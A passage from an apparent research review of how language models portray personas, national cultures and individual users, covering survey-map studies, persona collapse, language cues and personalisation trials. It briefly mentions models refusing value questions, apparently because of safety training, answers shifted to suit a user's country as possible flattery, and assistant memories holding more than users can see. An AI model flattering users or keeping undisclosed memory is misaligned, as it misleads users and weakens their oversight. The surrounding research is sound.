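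The responders always faced the uneven split. They accepted it 69% of the time at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5, so acceptance neither rose nor fell steadily with selfishness. Five models accepted every time, whatever their character. But the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, and responders' language shifted along with proposers'.

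Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the situation. For a responder, €8 is plainly better than nothing, whereas the proposer's decision leaves more room for interpretation. The descriptions may also not make clear what a responder should do. A selfish character would take the €8, but a kind one might take it too, to spare the other player a loss, and one who cared about justice might refuse. For five of the models, the researchers rewrote the descriptions to state what each character would want, for example by telling selfish responders that €8 is better than €0. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance then rose from −0.29 to +0.46. This shows that the responders' choices could change, but the new descriptions came close to dictating the answer.

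The paper also compares the models' responses with those of human responders, but it is inconsistent about whether selfish people accept more or fewer unfair offers. Its findings about proposers are more reliable.

The wording of the personas may explain why choices followed the character here and mostly didn't in *The Personality Illusion*. The selfish descriptions are about putting personal gain before other people, which closely matches the proposer's choice between gain and fairness. Being agreeable is less directly connected to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. A human actor would work out the connection by imagining the character, but the models did this much less reliably, at least when given only a few adjectives.

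### Everyday scenarios in six countries

Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) built a test from everyday situations rather than games with fixed payoffs. The test, CulturalPersonas, is described in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* and covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the US. For each country, they collected 30 widely cited academic articles and had GPT-4o extract ten social norms. GPT-4o then wrote ten scenarios for each norm and five questions for each scenario, one per Big Five trait, for a total of 500 questions per country and 3,000 in all. In one Brazilian scenario, a footballer misses a crucial shot in a local match in Rio. The agreeableness question is how the player might win back the team's trust, and the answers range from admitting the mistake openly to avoiding eye contact and shifting the blame.

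Two students who had grown up in each country reviewed the norms and a sample of 50 questions. They agreed about the norms at least 90% of the time. The only check on the other 450 questions was GPT-4o's review of its own work.

Dey and colleagues told three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to imagine being born and raised in one of the countries, and named two of its norms. They then compared the spread of the models' answers with the Big Five scores of real people there. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For whole-number scores from 1 to 5,

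$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F(k) - G(k) \right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of people who score $k$ or lower and $G(k)$ is the same share for the model. Suppose people are spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, and the model always scores 4. A third of the people would have to move two points, a third would have to move one point, and a third could stay where they are, so the distance is 1. A model that always scored 3 would match the human average exactly and still have a distance of two-thirds. The measure therefore penalises a model for having too little variety as well as for having the wrong average.

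With CulturalPersonas, the distance between the models' answers and people's was over 20% smaller than with existing tests. The models had the same country prompts in every test, so the improvement came from replacing statements like "I talk a lot" with questions about concrete local situations, as trait activation would predict.

Some of the measured improvement may come from the scoring. Where a test offered only a high or a low answer, the researchers scored it as 5 or 1, which tends to inflate that test's distance. Compared with three standard questionnaires, which use a full scale, the gain was 12% to 28%, depending on the country. When models wrote their own replies, as they do for chat users, the gains over other scenario tests were only 4% to 17%. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers simulated Brazilians and Indians by drawing repeatedly from a model's answer probabilities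 rather than by simulating individuals, so a realistic spread may only reflect the model's uncertainty.

When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to play a Japanese person whose mistake at work had upset a colleague, it offered to "bow deeply". Dey and colleagues count this as the most culturally appropriate of the answers they compare. It is more specific than a generic apology, but a Japanese reader might find it a cliché.

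### Whether the human scores can be trusted

The human data in this comparison have weaknesses too. The Saudi scores come from 98 people and the Japanese scores from 398, compared with more than 200,000 for the US. It is also uncertain how well Big Five questions measure personality outside rich countries.

*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) examined surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, mostly conducted face to face. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) When a questionnaire works, people's answers to three questions about conscientiousness correlate more closely with each other than with answers about other traits. The same 15 questions were tested in 23 datasets, and all 15 grouped as intended in only two. In the rest, between one and nine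 questions fitted a different trait better than their own. The results were worst for conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness.

Cultural differences are probably not the main cause. Among the 198,356 people who took the test on a website in 14 of the same countries, all 15 questions grouped correctly in 10 of those countries. The interviews seem to be part of the problem. When the researchers assigned interviewers at random in Kenya, the interviewer's identity accounted for 9% of the variation in answers. Some respondents also agreed with statements that contradicted each other, and weaker readers did so more often.

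Researchers who want a human benchmark for many countries therefore face a trade-off. Online volunteers' answers measure the traits better, but the volunteers are not representative of their countries. In Laajaj and colleagues' data, 81% of them had been to college, compared with 25% of the people in one large set of interviews. The human scores behind CulturalPersonas also come from an online personality test. The scores for India come from 2,841 people who chose to answer 120 questions about themselves, so a model that matched those scores perfectly might still differ considerably from India's population.

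### Many personas, few characters

Other researchers have studied whether a model can portray many different individuals. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue that, as well as producing plausible scores, simulated answers must vary as much as people's do and show the same relationships between traits.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models fall well short of this. They created 1,144 personas, each specified on 26 dimensions such as age, country, politics, hobbies and appearance, and had eight models answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each persona. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans.

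A set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. To measure coverage, the researchers drew a ball around each real person, just large enough to reach a few of that person's nearest neighbours, and counted the share of balls that contained at least one persona. A measure of clustering is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 as they clump together. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways a persona differs from those nearest to it. The researchers also checked how closely each persona's scores followed its assigned traits, and how many standard deviations separated personas with high and low levels of a trait.

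| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | Correlation with assigned traits | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

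Most models' personas gathered in a few clusters and differed from one another in far fewer ways than people do. The researchers call this persona collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama further trained on fictional characters, gave the neutral answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, was the exception. Its personas varied widely, but they hardly followed their descriptions, and few resembled any real respondent. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to fill the gaps.

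The models that followed their instructions best also exaggerated most. Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6 standard deviations between high and low personas. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with differences between groups of people, where a gap of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is rather harsh, because the prompts sort the personas by the trait being measured. If we compared the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait, the gap would be about 4. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap looks reasonable, but Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still greatly exaggerated.

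The personas also wrote short introductions of themselves. On average, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class, while 57% mentioned their politics. Yet when the same personas judged 131 moral scenarios, their assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in their answers. The researchers have no human answers to those scenarios, so we don't know how much politics should matter. But the persona experiments showed a similar pattern, in which a trait affected what the character said about itself much more than what it decided.

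The experiment was deliberately difficult. The researchers combined attributes at random and drew personas from many countries, so even a model that played every persona perfectly might not have reproduced the American sample. They tested none of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also tested no base models, so they can't tell whether the collapse began in pretraining or in assistant training.

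### Whether the right task brings out personality

A model's description of its own personality matters least to users. Someone planning a week of meals wouldn't ask the assistant to rate its agreeableness, and the rating would depend partly on how many other questions were asked with it.

Prolific's participants saw the models' style, and the evidence on style favours an elicitation gap. A few adjectives in a prompt can change how a model writes a post or justifies a decision. Models must therefore have learned broad character types in training, and an assistant that sounds bland by default could probably sound gloomy or wry on request. Finer distinctions are harder to get. If someone described a particular aunt in 26 details and asked for an assistant with her manner, they would probably get a generic aunt with two or three of those details. We would expect this if training had averaged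 its sources, but assistant training could have the same effect.

An assistant's character also includes its choices, such as whether it challenges a bad plan or recommends the riskier itinerary. Prompts changed choices most reliably when the description nearly named the option. An instruction to be blunt might therefore make the assistant's sentences blunter without making its advice less accommodating.

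The persona experiments can't confirm the task explanation in its original form, because they change the model's instructions as well as its task. Researchers could test it more directly by having several models write wedding toasts, condolence notes and arguments about films without a persona, then checking whether readers can tell which pieces came from the same model.

To test the effect of the cultural description, Dey and colleagues removed the country and its norms from the prompt but kept the scenarios and questions. For Brazil, the average distance from human answers rose by 31%, and the models' language became more neutral. In one scenario, a model had to give tactful feedback on a colleague's presentation. Without the cultural description, it said directly which section was in the wrong place. When the prompt mentioned Japan and its norms of group harmony, the same model thanked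 the colleague and offered to discuss its suggestions in private.

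## Telling the model a person's country or language

The prompts in the CulturalPersonas experiments named a country and stated two of its norms, so they supplied some of the cultural detail in the answers. Users who mention their background usually give much less, perhaps only "I'm from Jordan". Researchers have tested the effect of a bare label like this by asking a model questions from the World Values Survey with and without it.

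### How researchers place a model on the cultural map

Much of this work uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots countries on two axes according to their people's values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which give weight to religion, family and authority, to secular values. A country's position depends on ten survey measures: happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, views on homosexuality and abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children.

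Tao, Viberg and colleagues put five OpenAI models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024). They first rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses. For each question, they subtracted the average answer and divided by the standard deviation, so that a four-point question about happiness and a ten-point question about homosexuality would count equally. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of the answers that best separate one respondent from another, and used the two most informative sums as the axes.

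Next, they gave each model the same questions with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and allowed it to reply only with a number or an option. They tried ten wordings of the instruction, including "typical person" and "world citizen". They standardised the model's answers using the human averages and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human data, and converted the two sums, $P_1$ and $P_2$, to the units of the published map:

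$$x = 1.81\,P_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,P_2 - 0.01$$

The model's position is the average over the ten wordings. Its cultural distance from a country is the length of the straight line between their two points:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

Suppose a model's sums are 1.64 and 0.32, which put it at about (3.35, 0.50), roughly the average position of the GPT models. An imaginary country at (1.35, −1.00) is 2 units to the left and 1.5 units down, so the distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$. If naming the country moves the model to (0.75, −0.20), the distance falls to $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$. Naming the country closes 60% of the gap, although the model moves too far left and not far enough down.

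### What naming a country changes

By default, all five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's but 4.10 from Jordan's. Finland's and Jordan's answers must therefore be at least 3.90 apart, so any fixed set of default answers will be at least 1.95 from one of them. This fits the unknown-user explanation, because a model that isn't told the user's country can't match both. But that explanation can't account for why the default is so close to Finland and not somewhere in the middle. Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the English prompts, a skew in the training text and the American developers' values.

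They then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, for each of 107 countries and territories. The fit improved for 71% of these places with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on five open models, using the shorter wording "You are a citizen of X". The table gives average distances from both studies.

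| Model | Default distance | Distance with country named | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
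| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

The averages hide large differences between countries. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and to Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94.

A lower average distance also doesn't prove that a model knows much about each country. The default answers are near one edge of the map, so any prompt that pulls the answers towards the middle will bring them closer to most countries. One way to check is to compare the answers a model gives as a Ghanaian with those of people in Vietnam. If the model's answers fit Vietnam about as well as Ghana, the prompt has only weakened the Western default.

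Eren and colleagues also tested whether a better instruction would help. They used software that rewrites an instruction many times, measures the resulting distances for one set of countries and keeps the best version, which they then tested on other countries. In the best set-up, Llama 4's average distance fell to 0.82, less than half its distance with the plain label. Three of the other models also improved, but Llama 3.3 did best with the plain label. So at least some of the distance that remains after a simple prompt comes from the prompt's wording.

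*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different distance measure. Across six countries, country prompts improved the overall fit of seven of eight models. The United States had the best fit both with and without these prompts. Japan and China, which had the worst fit without them, improved by only 19% and 17%.

### How precise the positions are

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, confirmed the Western lean in a wider set of models but questioned how meaningful a single model's coordinates are. Ten of their twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side. But when they changed only the tone of the instruction, from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country by default. GPT-4o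 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about 3 units apart.

For each model and question, the researchers compared the variation caused by rewording and random sampling with the spread between different models' average answers. The variation was larger in 49 of 117 cases, so it is risky to say that one model is "more Swedish" than another. The result is weaker evidence against the shared Western lean, because if all the models gave similar Western answers, the spread between them would be small and the variation would look large by comparison.

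Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training text explains the lean, because Qwen models from China, trained heavily on Chinese text, fell on the same side of the map as American ones. However, they asked every question in English, and the Qwen models' training data may also have included a lot of English.

Two models had no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT refused the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to safety training. If they are right, safety training can hide a model's values on the questions that best distinguish cultures.

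### Religion is easier than trust in institutions

Ten questions are too few to show which parts of a culture a model gets right. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of asking a model 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 countries including Kenya and Canada. One way was to translate the question without naming the country. The others added "I am from X", "Answer as if you are from X" or "How do you think someone from X would answer?"

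The researchers measured how far each answer was from the spread of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows how much of the default distance each prompt removed. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from people's answers.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
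| "I am from X" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as if you are from X" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| "How do you think someone from X would answer?" | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages are lower than those from the cultural map partly because, as with the CulturalPersonas measure, a single answer from a model can't match the range of answers in a population. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, the best single answer would be 0.3 away. The models' default distances averaged 0.31 to 0.37, so they may have closed a much larger percentage of the gap that could be closed.

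All the models except Claude did best when asked to predict someone else's answer. They evidently had information about these countries that they didn't use when answering in the first person, which is an elicitation gap. The weak effect of "I am from X" is harder to interpret, even though it is the prompt closest to what a user would write. If someone from Jordan asks a chat model whether it trusts the police, it isn't obvious why the model should give a Jordanian's opinion, and changing its answer might even be flattery.

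The gains were largest on questions about religion and science, where the distance between GPT-5.4's predictions and people's answers fell by 0.187, compared with 0.073 overall. Some models also improved on gender roles and attitudes to work. Trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult, and Qwen3 moved slightly further from people's answers on both. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

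The same contrast appeared between countries. Three of the four models improved most for Jordan, and the improvements were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4's distance fell by just 0.025 for the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models can retrieve a rough outline of a country that differs sharply from the English-speaking default, but have trouble distinguishing between similar countries.

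### An occupation without a country

Users often mention their job without saying where they live. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer the ten map questions as members of 234 occupations, using instructions such as "You are an average human being working as an accountant".

Most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with many close to Protestant Europe. Within that region, accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved towards secular values, while religion and theology moved towards traditional ones. Design and counselling were among the fields furthest towards self-expression.

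The models had therefore learned some link between jobs and values, but their answers weren't neutral about the person's country. An accountant could live in Amman or Amsterdam, but the models' answers were closer to what we would expect from someone in Amsterdam. The study has no answers from real accountants or designers, so we can't tell from it whether the differences between jobs are accurate or just reflect popular images of those jobs.

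### Why the user's language is a weak cue

Someone who writes in Korean gives the model a clue about their background without mentioning it. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, this clue changed the answers, but three of the four models moved slightly away from the answers of people who speak the language.

Sometimes the model's answers change in the right direction. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they received the same information in English instead of Chinese. That matches an earlier finding about people.

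In *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), models did worse in Spanish than in English. The study compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants' ratings of how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. "Engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people, while "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger, assert the individual. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly, and European Americans expressed disengaging ones more strongly. All six models favoured engaging emotions for both groups, which was wrong for European Americans, so plentiful text about a group doesn't guarantee an accurate portrayal.

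When the researchers switched the prompts for Mexican and Chilean personas from Spanish to English, all six models matched the human patterns better. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 3 to 6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2 to 6, where a model gains a point for each pattern it reproduces and loses one for each it reverses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text.

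Another possible explanation is that a model tends to give lower ratings in Spanish. In the original set-up, the US characters answered in English and the Latin American characters in Spanish, so this tendency would distort comparisons between them. Switching to English would remove the distortion even if the model knew no more about Mexico in English than in Spanish. All the changes in score came from these comparisons, while the patterns within the Latin American ratings, such as stronger engaging than disengaging emotions, were the same in both languages.

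Having a model write in a language also has a different effect from telling it that it is a native speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions from an online forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. In one condition, the model read a question translated into one of 12 languages and answered in that language. In the other, it answered in English after being told that it was a native speaker of that language.

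One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". Writing in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested a sterner reply that told him to take responsibility. When the models had to choose a course of action, they recommended confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% in English with the native-speaker label and 28.8% in the other language. On average, the label moved the models' answers about a third as far from their English default as the language did.

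Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the difference, since its direction was the same in all 12 languages when Won and Hu kept only the most faithful translations. But they didn't collect advice from real Korean speakers, so we don't know which version is closer to what a Korean friend would say.

A language can fail as a cue even if the model has the relevant knowledge. It may not identify a country, since a Spanish speaker could live in Mexico, Chile, Spain or a bilingual household in Texas. The model may also treat the language as an instruction about which words to use, not as evidence about the user.

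Veselovsky and colleagues found good evidence for this second reason. They asked models questions such as which of two names was more common "here". Accuracy was usually at least 10 percentage points higher in English with the country stated than in the local language without it. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small multilingual model answering in Bengali. But the gap shrank greatly when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, before the question. One word can't supply information about which names are common in Bangladesh, so the model must already have contained it.

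A third possibility is that the language does bring up local knowledge, but the model's weaker command of the language hides the benefit. *The Masked Advantage* separates the two effects by also asking questions unrelated to culture. Suppose that switching from English to Bengali lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% on general questions, but only from 60% to 50% on questions about Bengal. The model loses 10 points less on the local questions, which suggests that Bengali helped it find local knowledge. The study found this advantage in nearly all the settings it covered.

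### Stereotypes and missing variety

The main objection to country labels is that they may produce stereotypes, which can be hard to distinguish from knowledge on the cultural map. A model whose only information about Jordanians was that they are religious could change its answers about God, homosexuality and abortion, which are three of the map's ten measures. Those changes alone would move it much closer to Jordan on the map.

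An improvement is therefore better evidence of knowledge when it extends to questions whose answers can't be guessed from a country's popular image. Wedgwood and colleagues' results are mixed by this standard. The models did well on religion, where differences between countries are widely known, but badly on trust in institutions, where they are not.

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, had GPT-4 answer a ten-question Big Five test in 2023 as an American or a South Korean. When each character answered in its own country's language, GPT-4 correctly reproduced which nationality scores higher on each of the five traits. But in the human data, South Koreans score lower than Americans on all five (counting emotional stability in place of neuroticism), so GPT-4 could have produced this result through a general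 tendency to give the Korean lower scores.

The researchers also gave both characters the same questionnaire, first in English and then in Korean, which isolates the effect of the label. The table shows how many points higher the American character scored on a scale from 2 to 14.

| Trait | Real people | GPT-4, English test | GPT-4, Korean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
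| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The label changed extraversion by far the most, although real Americans and South Koreans differed least on that trait. It understated their differences on every other trait. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 was relying on an image of Koreans as reserved. Switching to the Korean questionnaire had a separate effect, lowering even the American character's conscientiousness by 0.86 points, six times as much as the label did.

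Niszczota and colleagues reply that national stereotypes are often inaccurate, so they wouldn't help a model reproduce real differences. This reply would be strong if GPT-4 had matched the sizes of the differences, but it is much weaker because GPT-4 matched only their directions.

A label can also make people from the same country seem too similar. The human scores for American extraversion had a standard deviation of 2.90, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4's, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as much as possible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured variety by converting the spread of ratings into an effective number of categories:

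$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that give rating $i$ on the six-point scale. The result would be 1 if everyone chose the same rating and 6 if all six were equally common. For Mexicans the result was 5.26, but the models playing Mexicans averaged 3.3. For Americans, the figures were 4.94 and 2.79.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each received the same brief description 190 times, whereas the human answers came from different people. Asking one Mexican the same question 190 times would also produce much less variety than a survey. Still, when a model is given only a person's nationality, its answers should reflect uncertainty about that person, and their narrow range suggests that these models were overconfident.

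Writing tasks show a milder version of the problem. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write short stories repeatedly, with and without a stated country. Naming the country made each model's stories more alike, although for GPT-4o the average similarity only rose from 0.317 to 0.324. Some increase is natural when every story has the same setting. Another language model rated the stories written with a stated country as more stereotypical, which matters more to someone who wants a story about their own town.

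Models can produce much more variety when the prompt contains more than a nationality. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) created 93,312 characters from different combinations of religiosity, trust, national pride and seven other variables. When GPT-OSS 20B answered the survey as these characters, its answers covered a much wider area of the map than the countries do, so the model isn't restricted to Western answers. But the descriptions nearly stated the answers, since a character described as "very proud" of their country will say so in a survey. When allowed to choose where each character lived, the model chose North America and Europe most often.

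### How much a country label could help the pilot's users

Country labels help most when someone's country is far from the model's default, and even then they work better for well-known contrasts than for finer ones. With an optimised prompt, naming Jordan brought GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordanians on the cultural map, while naming the United States brought it only 0.14 units closer to Americans. A Jordanian user could therefore benefit a good deal, but a label can correct little for the participants in Prolific's pilot, who all lived in the United States.

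If those participants were right that the models didn't understand their background, adding "I'm American" to the prompt would hardly have helped. A narrower label might help more. If the woman from a Gujarati family in New Jersey had mentioned Gujarat, she would probably have got dal and rotli in place of some of the pasta. But the model would still have been inferring what she eats from her family's origin, which doesn't show whether she cooks Gujarati food every night or only when her parents visit.

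## Giving the model facts about the individual user

To plan a good week of meals for the woman in New Jersey, a model would need facts about her as an individual, such as which dishes she is tired of. If the unknown-user explanation is right, people should rate a model's answers higher when it has such facts. Researchers have tested this by giving a model a profile of the user, or a history of earlier conversations, and comparing its answers with those of a model that has neither.

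### Four ways to learn about a user

The simplest way for a model to get facts about a user is for the user to state them. In Prolific's tasks, participants could add any personal details they liked, but people don't always know which details will matter. The model can also prompt the user for details, either before it answers or gradually during the conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) compares this to a game of twenty questions.

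Software can also store a memory or profile of the user, drawn from earlier conversations or a form the user fills in, and add it to the prompt. Users rarely decide what it saves. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memories and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them. Users also can't always see what has been saved. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five assistants and found that, when asked about specific attributes, ChatGPT revealed 34.9 percentage points more of the test's personal details than its visible memory contained. For Claude, the difference was 3.6 points.

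Finally, the model can infer things from the user's wording. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, argue that a model learning to predict text should also take account of the writer:

$$P(X \mid H) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, H)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the words of a text $X$, and $H$ is the human context, meaning who is writing, to whom, where and when. Someone who begins "I'm going to" might continue with "temple" or "the pub", and knowing $H$ makes one of these more likely. Without $H$, training treats texts by the same person as unrelated, and a chat model has to infer the context from what the user has typed. A profile in the prompt supplies part of $H$ as ordinary text.

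In a first conversation, the model usually has no memory of the user. Unless the user shares something about themselves, either unprompted or when asked, the model can rely only on how their messages are worded.

### What real users think of personalised answers

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries judged models personalised for them. Two years earlier, they had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated answers from various models. In the new study, they talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked.

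All four models were versions of Llama. One had no information about the user, and another had a profile in its prompt, with either basic demographics or a fuller summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier answers. The researchers had further trained the other two on participants' old ratings, and one of these also had a learned numerical code for each person.

| Model | Share of first answers chosen as best | Average length in characters |
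|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 22.0% | 306 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 262 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, plus a personal code | 31.8% | 355 |

People chose the model given their profile less often than the one without it. Answer length explains this better than outdated profiles do, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57, and answers written with a profile were 44 characters shorter than generic ones. That difference alone would multiply their odds by about $1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$, close to the measured 0.80. The profile itself therefore probably did little harm in this comparison, but there is no sign that it helped.

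The personal code also made only a small difference. After full conversations, people rated the model with a personal code 1.46 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the model trained on everyone's ratings. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer trial at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about the people in one group. For a second group, it received summaries of their earlier sessions. For a third, it received a description based on a survey about their personality, hobbies and life events. The survey typically took 26 minutes to complete.

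People noticed the personalisation. They rated how well the chatbot knew them and tailored its answers 0.67 standard deviations higher with memory, and 0.79 higher with the survey, than with neither. But they didn't find the personalised chatbots more useful, competent or appropriate, and after the first session they were less inclined to take the advice. Remembered facts can't explain that reluctance in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions about how to personalise may be responsible.

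Some smaller studies are more favourable. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people preferred a personalised assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers researchers' interests from papers they select, then writes literature reviews for them. In an early test, all five participants preferred its reports to generic ones. A profile may help mainly when the right answer depends on who is asking. A researcher's background clearly affects which papers a review should include and which terms it should explain, whereas advice about setting boundaries with a friend may be much the same for most people.

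### Wrong inferences and unwanted details

Personalisation can fail because the model gets facts about the user wrong, picks irrelevant ones or uses good ones badly. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested for each of these failures separately in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using real people's conversations with chat models.

In the first step, a model listed lasting facts about each user, and three annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. The share of doubtful or wrong facts was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the invented ones that researchers often use. More than half of the facts that annotators were unsure about were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone "is learning French". In another case, the model credited the user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional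 cover letter. In a small test, a second model flagged unsupported facts and sent them back for revision, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

In the second step, annotators thought that about 20% of the facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request, but the models selected 40% to 60%. For example, one model selected "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question.

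Finally, the models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators rated 54.6% of these answers as equal to or worse than generic ones. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best, averaged only slightly above neutral. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and the actual users might have appreciated details that meant nothing to the annotators.

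Even an accurate fact about the user can be unwelcome. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes systems that use what they remember too often, too explicitly or in the wrong context. For example, a user who once mentioned a divorce may not want to hear about it when asking for a soup recipe. *OP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which unnecessary personal references made systems seem more intrusive. But in newer experiments, participants in the DeepMind trial found the personalised chatbots no creepier than the generic one, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators gave nearly the same ratings whether or not an answer explicitly mentioned a fact about the user.

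How the system obtained the information may matter more. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different methods of obtaining it. Methods based on what people deliberately tell a system, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### Biographies that lower accuracy

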